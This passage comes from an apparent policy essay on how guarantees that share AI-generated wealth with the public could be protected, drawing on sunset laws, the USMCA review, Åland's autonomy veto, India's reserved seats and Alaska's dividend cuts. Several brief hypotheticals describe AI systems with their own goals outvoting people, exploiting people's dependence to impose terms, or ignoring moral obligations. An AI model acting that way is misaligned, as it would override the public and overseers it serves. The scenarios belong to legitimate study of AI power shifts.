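The skeptics are right that a text can't enforce itself, but it can help people who are able to enforce it. In the example of the two groups of voters, the companies got away with stopping half the payments because neither group could count on the other. Suppose the guarantee had stated plainly that every adult must receive the same amount on the first of each month, and that cutting anyone's payment violated everyone's rights. A missed payment would have been obvious to the whole country on the same day, and the older voters couldn't have mistaken their bonus for an innocent adjustment, which would have changed what the companies expected to lose by stopping payments.

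In Levinson's similar account, elections show the public how much support a government has and give people a common signal to resist if the government ignores the result. Paraguay's precise rule on presidential terms seems to have worked this way in 2017. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, also question the habit of equating law with a government strong enough to enforce it. Ordinary people and businesses can punish a violator by refusing to deal with it, provided they agree on what it did wrong.

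Salib and Goldstein use the same idea. Once people and AI systems can trade, their game has two stable outcomes: both sides trade or both attack. Each side wants to do whatever the other does. By passing a law that recognizes AI contracts, people could show AI systems that they intend to trade, and that might be enough to lead both sides to trade instead of attacking.

Some people also keep promises because they think they should. *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Chafetz's response to Levinson, argues that officials respect constitutions partly out of a sense of moral obligation, which Levinson's account of their interests leaves out. A clear promise can make that obligation harder to explain away. This might influence the directors of an AI company, or the engineers they ask to break the promise, but it would not influence an AI that didn't care about moral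 obligations.

Even the failed promises had some effect. An 1868 treaty with the Sioux contained the same three-quarters rule as the Medicine Lodge Treaty, and Congress took the Black Hills in 1877 with signatures from only about a tenth of the men. In 1980, the Supreme Court declined to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, as it had presumed in *Lone Wolf*, and upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century of interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In Hong Kong's case, Britain could cite the declaration when it accused China of a breach. The United States ended the city's special trade treatment and imposed sanctions on officials, and Britain opened a route to citizenship for nearly three million people who held a British nationality it had created for Hong Kong before the handover. None of this restored the old system, but it gave many people a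 way out and penalized Beijing for the changes.

These benefits depended on outsiders who still had something to offer or withhold. If a company broke the 20-in-100 formula, other governments could close their markets to it, and a clear text would help them agree on when to do so. If AI systems didn't need anyone's markets or fear anyone's weapons, everyone could agree that a violation had occurred and still have no way to respond.

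As long as people have some way to respond, a review clause can weaken it. If a company bargains its rate down at a scheduled review, its critics have to persuade the public and foreign governments that a lawful new agreement is unfair, which is much harder than pointing to a missed payment.

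## What applies when a review ends without agreement

How far a company can bargain its rate down at a review depends on what people lose by refusing. A company that asks to pay 5 instead of 20 will not succeed if the old terms continue when talks fail, but it may succeed if payments stop. Two guarantees with the same review date and amendment threshold can therefore lead to very different bargains.

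### Offers that people can only accept or refuse

The standard account of this effect comes from a study of local budgets, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). In it, an official called the setter, such as a school superintendent, alone decides which budget to put on the ballot and wants the largest one that will pass. Voters can only accept or refuse it, and if they refuse, spending reverts to a level that the law has already fixed.

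Suppose the typical voter would like to spend 100 on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the superintendent's proposal would leave the schools with 80, the superintendent can get 120 approved, since both are 20 away from what the voter wants. The superintendent can get 160 if rejection would leave the schools with 40, and 200 if it would close them. If the default is already 100 or more, no larger budget can pass.

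One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The right size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on how rickety the old one is, as long as the new one is worth building. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

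The model implies, oddly, that voters can be better off when officials may raise some taxes without their approval. Requiring approval for every tax makes the default zero, which lets the setter threaten voters with having no service at all, even though the rule seems to protect them more. A public vote on each renewal of the 20-in-100 formula could have the same drawback, because people might approve almost anything if payments stopped whenever the vote failed.

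The same reasoning applies to a guarantee, except that the setter would want to pay less rather than spend more. If a company writes the only proposal, it has to offer people something worth at least 20 when they would get 20 without an agreement, but it can offer 1 when they would get nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal applied their result to sunset laws. Congress was then considering a bill that would have required it to review and reauthorize federal programs at least every five years. Supporters hoped to get rid of outdated programs, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill could strengthen the agencies that ran popular ones, because an overworked committee would approve a bloated budget rather than let funding for a program it valued fall to zero. They thought a default budget above zero would control spending better.

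The model covers a single vote with one proposer and no uncertainty. Voters who expected a better offer next month would have less reason to accept a bad one, and voters who could put their own proposal on the ballot would be in an even stronger position. Drafters could therefore give an independent body the right to submit a competing proposal at each review.

### Spending that continues and spending that lapses

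National budgets contain both kinds of default. Some US programs get money only if Congress approves it each year, while others, such as Medicare, continue under standing law until Congress changes it. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) compared the two using a model where two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves.

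"Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending: The Status Quo Effect" finds that spending on the public good is higher when it continues by default. The party in charge may later lose power, and whatever it has written into standing law will then be its fallback. If spending lapses every year, the party out of power has little to fall back on, and the party in charge can keep more of the budget for itself.

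Both parties initially prefer a default that continues the old terms if they are patient, if power changes hands often, and if they value the public good about equally. The condition about power may not hold for guarantees about AI, because a company or an AI system that expected to stay in power would have no reason to insure itself against losing it. People would still want the old terms to continue, but they would probably have to secure that default early, while the company or AI system was unsure of its future strength.

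When spending continues by default, a party that benefits from an outdated program can refuse to give it up. A follow-up paper by Bowen, Chen, Eraslan and Zápal, *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, found that relying only on continuing programs or only on lapsing ones is typically inefficient over time. Sunset provisions can help by adding flexibility, and so can programs whose spending depends on circumstances, such as a formula that automatically raises the public's share when wages fall. The theory therefore favors a continuing default for protecting the weaker side, but it doesn't show that every rule should continue unchanged.

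Contract theorists also came to see the importance of defaults, but by studying how to protect investments. A supplier that builds a factory to serve one customer risks the customer demanding a lower price once it is built. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, and Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, looked for contracts that would make such investments safe even though the two sides could later agree to rewrite the contract.

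In both papers, either side can insist on the original contract if the new talks fail. The original terms therefore set the two sides' disagreement payoffs, also called the threat point. Aghion and colleagues showed that a well-chosen default, combined with a rule that gives one side the bargaining power in later talks, can lead both sides to invest efficiently. Nöldeke and Schmidt achieved this with an option contract, in which the seller decides whether to deliver and the payment depends on that choice.

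If this carries over to guarantees, the drafters only need terms that would be tolerable to fall back on. They don't have to foresee the best terms for 2045, because later talks can improve the terms. But both papers assume a court will enforce the original contract against either side, and people may not be able to count on that.

### The 20-in-100 promise under two defaults

A numerical example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose that by the first review, people and the stronger party could share 100 a year under updated terms. The old formula still gives people 20, but companies now keep AI out of useful products and shuffle income between subsidiaries to fit an outdated definition. This wastes 30 and leaves the stronger party with 50.

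If the formula lapses and nothing replaces it, people get nothing and the stronger party gets 70. The other 30 is still lost, but to disputes over permits and rules that nobody has settled. In either case, a new agreement would recover the 30. People are weak bargainers, so they would get only a tenth of that gain, or 3, on top of their disagreement payoff.

| Rule | People if talks fail | Stronger party if talks fail | People in the end | Stronger party in the end |
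| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revisable, old terms continue | 20 | 50 | 23 | 77 |
| Revisable, old terms lapse | 0 | 70 | 3 | 97 |
| Nobody can revise the terms | No talks | No talks | 20 | 50 |

The two revisable promises differ only in their default, but people get 23 when the terms continue by default and 3 when they lapse. Better bargaining wouldn't close the gap. Even if people could win half of the gain instead of a tenth, they would get 15 after a lapse, which is less than they would get under continuing terms if they won none of the gain.

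If the old terms continue when a review ends without agreement, both sides also do better with a revisable promise than with one that nobody can change. People gain 3 and the stronger party gains 27. That split is lopsided, but it gives the stronger party a reason to keep the promise.

Suppose the stronger party can also break the promise. If it does, the two sides bargain as if the formula had lapsed, and the stronger party gets 97, less whatever penalty courts, voters or other governments can impose. It gets 77 by honoring the revisable promise, so a penalty of 20 removes the gain from breaking it. The penalty has to be 47 for a promise that nobody can revise, because honoring that promise gives the stronger party only 50.

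If the largest penalty anyone can impose is 30, people get 23 under the revisable promise, which survives, but only 3 under the rigid one, which breaks. Revisability protects people here because it makes the promise less burdensome for the party that might break it. Koremenos's account of the coffee agreements relied on the same effect, since growers with rising output had less reason to cheat when they could seek a new quota.

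The advantage depends on how poorly the old terms fit current conditions. If misfit wasted 10 instead of 30, so that the old terms gave people 20 and the stronger party 70, the revisable promise would need a penalty of 18 and the rigid one a penalty of 27. With no misfit, both would need 17, so the right to revise would not lower the penalty needed.

### What the illustration takes for granted

Someone has to keep enforcing the old terms while the parties negotiate. If payments stop during a three-year dispute, people are living under the lapsing default, whatever the text provides. A court could order a company to keep paying or to put several years' money in a separate account before each review. For an AI system with its own goals, the same penalty of 20 would have to come from something people could still do to it, such as cutting its electricity.

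The talks also have to succeed. If the stronger party sees an even chance of reaching a new agreement, it expects 63.5 from honoring the revisable promise, the average of 77 if the talks succeed and 50 if they fail. The penalty needed to prevent a breach then rises from 20 to 33.5. If the public used its secure fallback to refuse every reasonable repair, the revisable promise would gradually become a rigid one.

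Old terms may also lose value to people. If inflation or a new accounting method had reduced the 20 to 5 and left the stronger party with 65, revision would give people only 8. One way to protect the value of the old terms is a clause like the one from Qatar that O'Keefe described, which preserved the economic balance of a contract. Another would be a payment that rises with the cost of food, housing and energy.

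The penalty may also differ between the two promises. As critics of review clauses fear, a lawful review can make a cut look respectable. In the illustration, though, people never agree to less than 20, because they can refuse and keep what they have. The danger is greater if the payments lapse, because the stronger party can then pay 3 without committing a breach that others could punish.

Finally, the stronger party must be unable to make refusal more painful. This may be the hardest condition to meet when the two sides deal with each other on many subjects. Expiry dates in American states and the review of the USMCA suggest how a party can use a default to win concessions.

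### How state legislatures use the threat of expiry

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and most American states have had one at some point. These laws typically make an agency or licensing board expire after four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected the results of 505 recent reviews in 11 states. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws and renewed 401. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounted for 79 of the 104. In the other ten states, legislatures ended only about 11% of the boards or laws they reviewed.

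Reviews can take hundreds or thousands of hours, and most boards survive them, so it is puzzling that legislatures keep holding them. Baugus and Bose first suspected that legislators were using the threat of closure to extract donations and favors from the professions the boards regulate. They found some circumstantial evidence of this, but in many states it was weak or absent.

They concluded that legislatures use the reviews mainly to bargain with governors. Once a legislature has created an agency, the governor usually runs it and can pull it away from what the legislature wanted. Threatening to cut a whole department's budget is too drastic to be believable, and most state legislators work part-time, so they have trouble watching agencies closely. A sunset law closes one particular agency by default, so a governor or regulated profession that wants to keep it has to offer the legislature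 something.

A Texas state senator, Carl Parker, said that with the threat of a sunset, "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". Texas carried out that threat when it let the board that licensed and regulated dentists expire, after that board and another failed to work out a compromise that the legislature would accept.

Baugus and Bose show that the threat is real, but they don't measure how far it moves agencies toward what legislators want. Their small sample of individual reviews, which they call nonscientific, is consistent with their explanation. Of the 15 reviews, seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, two to abolition, and one to a postponed decision.

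This is compatible with Romer and Rosenthal's view that sunset laws could strengthen agencies, because the effect depends on whether the legislature can accept a lapse. Congress can't let national defense expire, so the defense department could use the deadline to demand more. A state legislature can easily do without a separate board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current. Maryland closed its board after a review and put a smaller committee under the nursing board.

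People who depended on AI payments for their rent would be in a similar position to the electrologists' board. A company or an AI system that no longer needed them could easily accept a lapse, so it would only need to threaten to let the date pass.

The threat can also work in people's favor if the stronger party wants the thing that expires. A legislature could give AI companies data center permits that lapse if a review fails, while payments to the public continue. Suppose that without a deal, people would keep 20 and the companies' 50 would fall to 30. A new agreement would then add 50 to the combined total, and people would get 25 instead of 23. The arrangement would help mostly by making the companies eager to settle. It would work only while the companies still needed the permits and the legislature was willing to withhold them.

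### The first review of the USMCA

The United States first proposed a five-year sunset clause that would have ended the USMCA unless all three countries actively chose to continue it, according to *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) reports that an American trade official argued that the clause would stop the pact from going "out of date", and that bringing countries to the table takes a fair amount of political pressure. Some members of Congress shared Canada's and Mexico's worry that the clause would discourage investment.

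The compromise, Article 34.7, lengthened the pact's term and changed what happens when a country refuses to extend it. Under the original proposal, one refusal after five years would have ended the pact. Under Article 34.7, a refusal at the six-year review leaves the pact in force for another ten years, with a review every year. The three countries can extend it for 16 years at any time before July 2036 if their heads of government confirm this in writing.

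The five-year version would have come up for renewal in the summer of 2025, a few months into President Trump's second term. Canada and Mexico would have had to negotiate knowing that duty-free trade would end if the president did nothing.

The review took place by video on July 1, 2026. Canada had supported an extension in a letter a month earlier, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, had signed a letter requesting one. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, announced that the United States would not renew the pact "in its current form" but would keep talking to both countries about the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits.

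White & Case's client note *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) pointed out that the refusal did not remove any existing right. Tariff preferences, investment protections and dispute settlement procedures all stayed in force by default, which is what Canada and Mexico had bargained for.

Brookings called the review a procedural success, mainly because the governments followed the steps that the treaty and Congress had laid down. The American government held its consultations, and the three countries' trade commission met on time. Brookings also thinks regular reviews can renew a trade pact's legitimacy. NAFTA had no such review, and by 2016 both major American presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it. But Brookings argues that wider disputes over tariffs and migration crowded out a chance to update the pact's rules on subjects such as digital trade, AI and critical minerals.

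A less comfortable reading is that the United States used the review to press its partners for concessions. Forbes México's *EU dice que avanza en negociaciones comerciales con México* (2026) reports that Greer said in mid-July that talks with Mexico were advancing, but that Canada had not yet made the concessions Trump had asked for. The United States was negotiating separately with each of the pact's other two members. It had held two formal rounds with Mexico before the review, while Canada had not begun negotiating over specific text.

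Supporters of the American position accept that the review gave Washington leverage. The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wrote that the review would not be "a mere formality" and that an impasse would be the first step towards a sunset. Several members of Congress and industry groups saw the refusal as a chance to get a better agreement. These supporters think a review that always ended in renewal would be pointless.

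Both readings fit the events. The procedure ran as written, and it gave the strongest member a scheduled chance to withhold something the others wanted. The dispute is partly over whether the existing terms were fair to the United States, and Brookings's judgment of the procedure doesn't settle that.

### A default that weakens with time

Canada and Mexico have a secure fallback for now because the pact continues without a new deal, but that fallback weakens with each annual review. In July 2026 the pact had ten years left to run, and by the 2035 review it will have only one year left. The default when the parties fail to agree therefore shifts gradually from continuation to expiry.

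In the 20-in-100 illustration, suppose the parties are bargaining over the next 16 years, and that without a deal the old terms run out and nothing replaces them. People can bargain for an average of 15.5 a year if the old terms have ten years left, but only 4.25 if they have one year left. Both sides lose from delay, since the misfit keeps wasting 30 a year, so the stronger party might not wait. But a patient one could use the approaching expiry date to hold out for more.

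Any member country can also leave the USMCA on six months' notice, without waiting for 2036. In the illustration, a stronger party that could lawfully leave without penalty would compare 77 with 97 and leave. A guarantee with such an exit continues by default only as long as leaving would bring other losses.

The United States has such reasons. Blanco (2026), in *What ‘Not Renewed’ Means*, notes that Canada and Mexico together bought about a third of American goods exports in 2025, and that each dollar of manufactured goods imported from Mexico contains an estimated 30 cents of American content. American carmakers have warned that major changes to the pact could make it hard to keep offering affordable models. But the dependence is uneven, since Canada took about 15% of American goods exports while the United States supplied nearly 59% of Canada's goods imports.

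An AI company that still needed workers and customers might stay in a guarantee for similar reasons. If it no longer needed them, a right to leave on six months' notice would be worth far more to the company than any concession it could win at a review.

### Pressure from outside the agreement

In August, soon after the review, Canada walked away from talks on tariff relief, and the United States introduced 50% tariffs on Canadian furniture, electronics, industrial machinery and other products. It imposed them under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets a president tax imports from countries that discriminate against American commerce. Percival (2026) explains in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* that these tariffs have no general exemption for goods that qualify for preferential treatment under the USMCA.

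Canada answered in September with tariffs on about $20 billion of American goods, and the United States then banned imports of certain Canadian alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and dairy products. Trump has also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars and parts to 50% on January 1, 2027.

The USMCA is still in force, but the United States now taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50%, according to an estimate in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026). That is a small part of a goods trade worth $716 billion in 2025, although separate American tariffs also apply to steel, aluminum, cars and lumber. The treaty's default has preserved much of Canada's position, but it hasn't stopped the United States from making the lack of a deal more expensive.

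The review clause does not account for all of this. The US government says the August tariffs respond to Canada's treatment of American alcohol, dairy products and vehicles. The president could have imposed them even if the trade pact had no review date. Opponents are challenging the Section 338 tariffs at the US Court of International Trade, so a court may yet limit this kind of pressure.

The tariffs have nevertheless become tied to the review. In November, Dominic LeBlanc, Canada's minister for trade with the United States, said that an arrangement to reduce the tariffs could lead to a formal review process, according to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026) maintained by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals. Canada is thus negotiating over tariffs imposed outside the treaty before it negotiates the treaty's own terms.

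Outside pressure of this sort can undo much of the benefit of a continuing default. In the 20-in-100 illustration, suppose the formula stays in force during the talks, but the stronger party can make people lose 15 in some other way, perhaps by raising the price of an AI service that hospitals depend on. People's disagreement payoff falls from 20 to 5. The total gain from a new agreement would then be 45, including the 15 recovered by ending the pressure, and people would end up with 9.5 instead of 23. Even if the pressure also made the stronger party lose 5 when talks failed, people would get only 10.

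Drafters could forbid retaliation during a review, or let people recover any losses it caused. But they would have to anticipate the forms it might take, and a party that supplies most of a society's medicine, software and advice could retaliate in many ways. An AI system with its own goals might not need to make an explicit threat, since people who relied on it would understand what they could lose by refusing its terms.

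### The danger of an interim deal

By early December 2026, the three governments were trying to reach at least a partial agreement. Sheinbaum hoped for a deal with the United States that month, but the two countries had not announced a date for their fourth formal round of talks. Canada hoped for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reported that Greer saw the summit as an opportunity for an interim agreement among all three.

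Canada's aims have already narrowed. Its chief negotiator, Janice Charette, said the objective was the lowest possible tariffs on as few products as possible, and acknowledged that Canada might not return to tariff-free trade. In November, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) quoted Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying that the United States had "fundamentally changed its trade objectives".

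Steve Verheul, who helped negotiate the USMCA for Canada, has warned against accepting an interim deal that includes permanent baseline tariffs on steel, aluminum and cars. He thinks this could make it much harder to restore tariff-free trade in the wider talks that follow. The interim deal could become the new default in those talks.

The same thing could happen to a guarantee of AI income. Suppose people agree to take 12 instead of 20 while negotiations continue, the companies keep the other 8, and the outdated formula still wastes 30. If the interim terms continue when the later talks fail, people will bargain up from 12, and the final agreement will give them 15 instead of 23. They could avoid this by putting a sunset clause on the concession, so that the payment returns to 20 on a set date unless both sides agree to something else.

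## Who must consent to a change

A default that keeps the old terms in force protects people only while nobody can change those terms without their consent. If the other side can pass an amendment by itself, it need not wait for an expiry date. Drafters usually guard against this with a high amendment threshold, such as two-thirds of the votes. How much this protects people depends on who holds the votes, which can change even if the threshold stays the same.

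### A veto that shrinks

Suppose that changing the 20-in-100 formula takes two-thirds of the votes, and that votes follow the ownership of assets, as they do in most companies. Ordinary people own 60% of all assets. The rest belongs to the owners of AI companies, or to AI systems themselves if the law lets them hold property. Ordinary people can block any amendment as long as they hold more than a third of the votes.

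If AI assets grow faster than everything else, people's share might shrink by a tenth each year, from 60% to 35.4% after five years. In the sixth year it falls to 31.9%, and the other side can rewrite the formula without people's consent. People can lose this veto even while getting richer. If total assets grow by 20% a year, theirs grow by 8%, and they are 59% richer after six years.

A higher threshold delays the loss, but the delay is shorter when power shifts faster.

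| Votes needed to amend | Veto lost if people's share shrinks by a tenth a year | Veto lost if it shrinks by a fifth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | 2nd year | 1st year |
| Two-thirds | 6th year | 3rd year |
| Three-quarters | 9th year | 4th year |
| Nine-tenths | 18th year | 9th year |

The table is based on full turnout, but small shareholders often don't vote. If people cast only half their votes and the other side casts all of its own, a rule requiring two-thirds of votes cast stops protecting people in the second year. Requiring two-thirds of all votes, whether cast or not, would avoid this.

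A company can also shrink a holder's share by issuing new stock. A public fund like the one in Sanders's bill might start with half of a company's shares. If the company then issued new shares to other investors, increasing the total by half, the fund would own only a third of the company without having sold anything.

### Counting people instead of assets

With one vote per person, the owners of AI gain no votes by getting richer. If they are 5% of the population, they have 5% of the votes, even if they own nearly everything. They can still spend money to influence how other people vote, but other people don't automatically lose their veto as the owners' wealth grows.

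The weak point is then the definition of a voter. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives the vote to a million AI systems, whose number doubles every year. After seven years there are 128 million AI voters, enough for a simple majority. After eight there are 256 million, more than two-thirds of the electorate, so requiring a two-thirds majority delays the change by one year. If a company directs how the AI systems vote, it controls their votes. If they have goals of their own, they could outvote people without anyone directing them.

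Rules about who may vote are often easier to change than a constitution. A legislature could admit new voters by an ordinary majority and then use their votes to reach the two-thirds needed to amend a guarantee. Beijing did something similar when it enlarged Hong Kong's legislature and reduced the directly elected share. A high threshold for amending a guarantee therefore protects it only if changing the electorate requires an equally high one.

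Freezing the electorate would be a mistake too. Most past enlargements gave the vote to people who should already have had it, and some AI systems might one day have a good claim to it. Drafters could let new voters take part in everything else but require a separate majority of the people the guarantee protects for any change to it.

### Åland's veto

Requiring a protected group's separate consent gives the group a veto, however small the group is. Åland, a group of mostly Swedish-speaking islands in the Baltic, has about 30,000 of Finland's 5.6 million people. The islands elect one of the 200 members of Finland's parliament, who could not block a national law alone.

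Finland granted Åland autonomy in 1920, when many islanders wanted to join Sweden, and the League of Nations affirmed the arrangement in 1921. New Autonomy Acts followed in 1951 and 1991. Åland's legislature approved the latest Act, according to its preamble in a translation reposted by Tamil Nation as *Act on the Autonomy of Aaland, 1991* (1997).

Åland's veto also covers changes to the consent rule itself, so Finland can't repeal that rule alone and then rewrite the rest of the Act. In January 2000, Finland amended several parts of the Act, including section 69(1), which governs how Åland's parliament consents to changes. The official text, Ålands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av självstyrelselagen för Åland* (2000), shows that both parliaments had to pass the amendment.

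Åland also has some control over its electorate. Only people with a local status called the right of domicile can vote for its parliament. Finnish citizens who move there can normally get this status after five years if they know enough Swedish. Settlers from the mainland therefore can't quickly outvote the islanders. According to World Autonomies, 87.2% of the population had Swedish as their first language in 2017 and 4.7% had Finnish.

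The arrangement has lasted more than a century beside a far larger state, but the consent rule may not be the main reason. Finland has had little to gain by breaking it, and Sweden would certainly have objected. The Medicine Lodge Treaty also gave the Kiowa and Comanche a veto, but over land that settlers badly wanted, and Congress overrode it.

### What a veto costs

A group that can block a harmful change can usually block a useful one as well. When the Finnish Ministry of Justice requested comments on a draft fourth Autonomy Act for Åland in *Utlåtandebegäran om regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till Ålands självstyrelselag* (2026), it said that preparation had already taken 15 years. A committee with members from every group in Finland's parliament and from Åland's parties had started work in 2013. The Finnish Government's 2021 draft, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen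 med förslag till Ålands självstyrelselag*, aimed to let self-government develop more smoothly than the current Act allows.

The reform proposed in the Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Reform of the Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2026) could benefit Åland by giving it more power over international obligations and more influence on how Finland prepares for European Union decisions. The need for two parliaments to agree probably slowed the reform, though disputes over money and powers can delay a law for years even when only one parliament decides.

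Vetoes can also reward people for holding out. In the earlier illustration, the outdated 20-in-100 formula wasted 30 a year, which better terms could recover. Suppose ten groups each receive 2 under the formula, and all ten must agree to a change. Any one group can block the whole gain of 30, so each might demand an extra 5 for its consent. Their demands would total 50, more than the change is worth, and the old terms would remain.

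Requiring only seven of the ten groups to agree makes holding out for concessions less likely, since the others can go ahead without the greediest three. If each group is 90% likely to accept a good change and decides independently, all ten accept it only 35% of the time, but at least seven do so 99% of the time. If each group is 40% likely to accept a bad change, at least seven accept it about 5% of the time, and all ten almost never do.

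But if only seven of the ten protected groups must consent, a company can buy off a majority. It could raise the payment to seven groups from 2 to 2.5 and stop paying the other three. The amendment would pass, and the company's bill would fall from 20 to 17.5. Drafters could prevent this by requiring any cut to fall equally on every group, so that no group could gain by voting to cut another's payment.

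### Seats that India has to renew

India's constitution reserves seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, for members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. These are official categories for groups that have suffered caste discrimination or long exclusion. All voters in a reserved constituency can vote, but only members of the relevant group can stand for election. Article 334 originally set the reservations to expire after ten years, in 1960.

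India's Parliament has extended the reservation of legislative seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes seven times, in 1959, 1969, 1980, 1989, 1999, 2009 and 2019, according to GKToday's *One Hundred and Fourth Amendment of the Constitution of India*. The reservation now runs until January 2030.

iPleaders, a legal education site, counts 84 seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes and 47 for the Scheduled Tribes, out of 543. Together that is 24% of the house, while a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of those voting. The members in these seats could not have won an extension by themselves. But the two groups make up about a quarter of India's population, so a party that let the seats lapse would risk losing an enormous number of votes. The inequality that the seats were meant to address had also persisted, which gave members of other groups a reason to support renewal.

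Article 334 set the same deadline for nominating Anglo-Indians, a small community of mixed Indian and European descent. The president could nominate up to two of them to the Lok Sabha, and a state governor could nominate one to the state assembly. In December 2019, the government introduced a bill to extend the reserved seats for another decade (PRS Legislative Research, *The Constitution (One Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Bill, 2019*). The bill did not extend the Anglo-Indian nominations, which ended in January 2020.

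The nominations could end without an amendment abolishing them and without Anglo-Indians' consent. Anglo-Indian representation already depended on the goodwill of others. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *126th Constitutional Amendment Bill* notes that no Anglo-Indian had been nominated to the Lok Sabha then sitting, although several state assemblies had one Anglo-Indian member each.

Parliament kept the provision it still thought necessary and dropped one originally meant to last ten years, so supporters of sunset clauses could say that the system worked. But the larger groups also had far more votes, and we can't tell from this case whether Parliament kept their provision because of their greater need or their greater power. A public that had lost its leverage might lose its guarantee as the Anglo-Indians did, even if its need had grown.

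### Alaska's fund and Alaska's dividend

Alaska has come closer than most places to giving everyone a guaranteed share of a new source of wealth. In 1976, when the state expected large oil revenues, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state can use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income. Changing that would require another constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

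The annual dividend to residents has much weaker protection. A state law sets the formula, under which the state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years, transfers half of that to a dividend account, and divides the available money among everyone eligible. In *What would the amount of the PFD have been*, Brad Keithley, who campaigns for full payments, calculates that the 21% came to $2.758 billion for the 2016 dividend, and half of that was $1.379 billion. After adjustments, each resident should have received $2,052, according to an opinion piece in the Alaska Watchman (2026).

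The state followed the formula for more than three decades. In June 2016, with oil revenue down, Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut dividend funding from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Overriding him would have taken three-quarters of the legislature, or 45 of its 60 members. The legislature met in July but didn't vote to override, and each resident got $1,022.

One current and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to decide how to spend public money. The legislators argued that the 1976 amendment made an exception for the fund's income, because it sent that income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and the dividend formula was a law.

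The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), holding that the exception covered money going into the fund but not income coming out. The justices found no sign that voters in 1976 thought they were giving the legislature such broad power, and would have expected some public debate if they had. The formula could not guarantee a payment, because the legislature had to appropriate the money each year and the governor could veto the appropriation.

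The formula is still in state law, but the legislature has set the payment by political decision ever since. No official series shows what the formula would have paid each year, so the formula amounts for the years below come from the Alaska Watchman, Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), a 2024 projection by Keithley, NASBO's *Alaska Budget* and an estimate presented to the Alaska Legislature.

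| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid | Energy relief paid with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | None |
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 | None |
| 2024 | About $3,644 | $1,404 | $298 |
| 2025 | About $3,892 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | About $3,650 | $1,000 | $200 |

The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists payments of $1,600 in 2018, $1,606 in 2019, $992 in 2020, $1,114 in 2021, $3,284 in 2022 (including $662 of energy relief) and $1,312 in 2023. Keithley calculates that the cut to the dividend was larger than the payment in five of the eight years from 2016 to 2023. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after inflation.

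The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) shows how the latest dividend was set. The governor proposed $2.366 billion, enough for the full formula. The House cut this to $992 million, or about $1,500 per recipient, and the Senate cut it to $674 million, or $1,000 per recipient, which became law. The lowest figure was also adopted in 2016, when the legislature wanted to pay in full and the governor didn't. Whoever wants to pay least is in the strongest position, because residents get nothing unless both houses appropriate the money, and the governor can reduce an appropriation but can't increase it.

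There is a serious case for the dividend cuts. The fund now pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to the Chilkat Valley News, while oil supplies only about a third of state revenue. The fund provided about $3.7 billion for the budget in fiscal 2025, and a full dividend in 2026 would have cost about two-thirds of that. A dividend fixed in the constitution would have forced Alaska to cut services, raise taxes or change the constitution. The Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702* reports that some lawmakers think the state needs a new formula to keep its finances and the fund sound.

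Opponents answer that the legislature could have raised the money more fairly. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, puts the 2026 payments about $1.8 billion below the formula amount and cites an economist who called the cuts the most regressive tax ever proposed. Because everyone loses the same amount, poor households lose the largest share of their income.

Alaskans still have bargaining power, which a public no longer needed by AI companies might lose. Nearly all of them receive the dividend, they can vote out the people who set it, and since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. The dividend's popularity seems to have prevented its abolition but not kept it at the level set by the formula. So Levinson's argument that people defend benefits they have come to rely on may apply better to a program's existence than to the amount it pays.

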